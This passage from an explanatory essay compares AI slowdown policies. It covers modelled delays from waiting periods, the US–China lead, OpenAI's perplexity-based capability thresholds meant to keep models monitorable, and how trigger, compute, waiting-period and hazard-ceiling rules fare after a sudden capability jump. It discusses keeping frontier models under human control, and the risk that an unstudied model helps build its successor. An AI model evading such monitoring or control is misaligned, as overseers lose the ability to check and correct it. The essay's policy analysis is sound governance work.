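Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but expects it to have a modest effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI development gives median delays for two milestones.

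| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, and he stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

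Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research than rely on capability thresholds. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower development rather than an extra year or two. Because that is much longer than the American lead over China, he thinks it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing to China.

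Häggström objects to the offer's conditions as well as its length. Amodei has adopted only the 14-day wait on his own and wants the longer one to apply to everyone. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

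Others object that any delay shrinks the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the rival kept up its pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months could use up anywhere from less than half of the lead (3.5 months out of eight) to more than all of it (5 months against a lead of four). But the rival may slow down too if it can no longer copy the leader's new advances. The same group thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely.

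Amodei wants to protect the lead in other ways, with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. In his commentary on the essay, Zvi agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If the lead is that secure, though, the United States could also wait longer than 90 days.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's proposals, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if people could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards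 were sufficient. At the first, it would above all have to show that it could still monitor its models.

OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a week earlier, on a scale where lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects another group of transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

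Perplexity has an advantage for a rule of this kind because it usually improves smoothly during training and a developer can measure it as often as it likes. The developer could therefore stop a training run very close to an agreed limit, but it wouldn't know in advance what the model would be able to do at that point. Suppose developers agreed never to improve the score by more than 0.05 at a time, which is less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One permitted step, from 0.81 to 0.76, would start before the cyber abilities appeared and end with a model that solves open problems in mathematics. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

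Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between them came mostly from post-training and reasoning, so a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and proposes using other measurements too. He also acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare.

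OpenAI wants developers to agree on the thresholds among themselves, while Amodei wants a law. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and it cites the competitive disadvantage caused by its own pause in September. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company hasn't said where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement.

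### How each rule fares under a jump

The next table applies the rules to the earlier case, in which a 25-point jump leaves a model 10 points above the danger level. Here the model is in internal use.

| Rule | What someone must observe | Effect after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger level with a pause | Capability at each check | The model stays in use until a check finds the crossing and the response ends |
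| Speed limit on compute | Compute used for training | None, if the new method needs little compute |
| Speed limit on capability | Gain since the last check | The developer has already broken the limit, but can stop using the model once it measures the gain |
| Waiting period | When training ended and which work the model does | The model cannot help build its successor for a time, but other uses can continue |
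| Hazard ceiling | Monthly chance of catastrophe | The developer must reduce the hazard or stop using the model, once someone has estimated the new hazard |

A waiting period that doesn't restrict other uses can leave much more risk than a trigger. At the 1 percent monthly hazard used earlier, a trigger with quarterly checks and a one-month response leaves a 2.5 percent chance of catastrophe. With only a waiting period, the system stays in use until safeguards have caught up, which takes seven and a half months at 16 points a year and leaves a 7.2 percent chance. However, a waiting period keeps the new model from speeding up research before anyone has studied it, while a trigger does this only if the developer tests the model in time.

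The hazard ceiling limits the quantity that matters most, but assessors would have to estimate the hazard of a model that nobody yet understands. If this took four months, the system would stay in use longer than under the trigger rule.

A regulator could combine the rules so that each covers something the others miss. It could require a developer to test every significantly stronger model before any internal use, and to wait before using the model for research even if it passes. The test would detect a jump that the developer knows how to measure. If the test missed the jump, evaluators would have two or three months to find it before the model began to influence its successor, though anyone using the model for other work would still be exposed to its risks.
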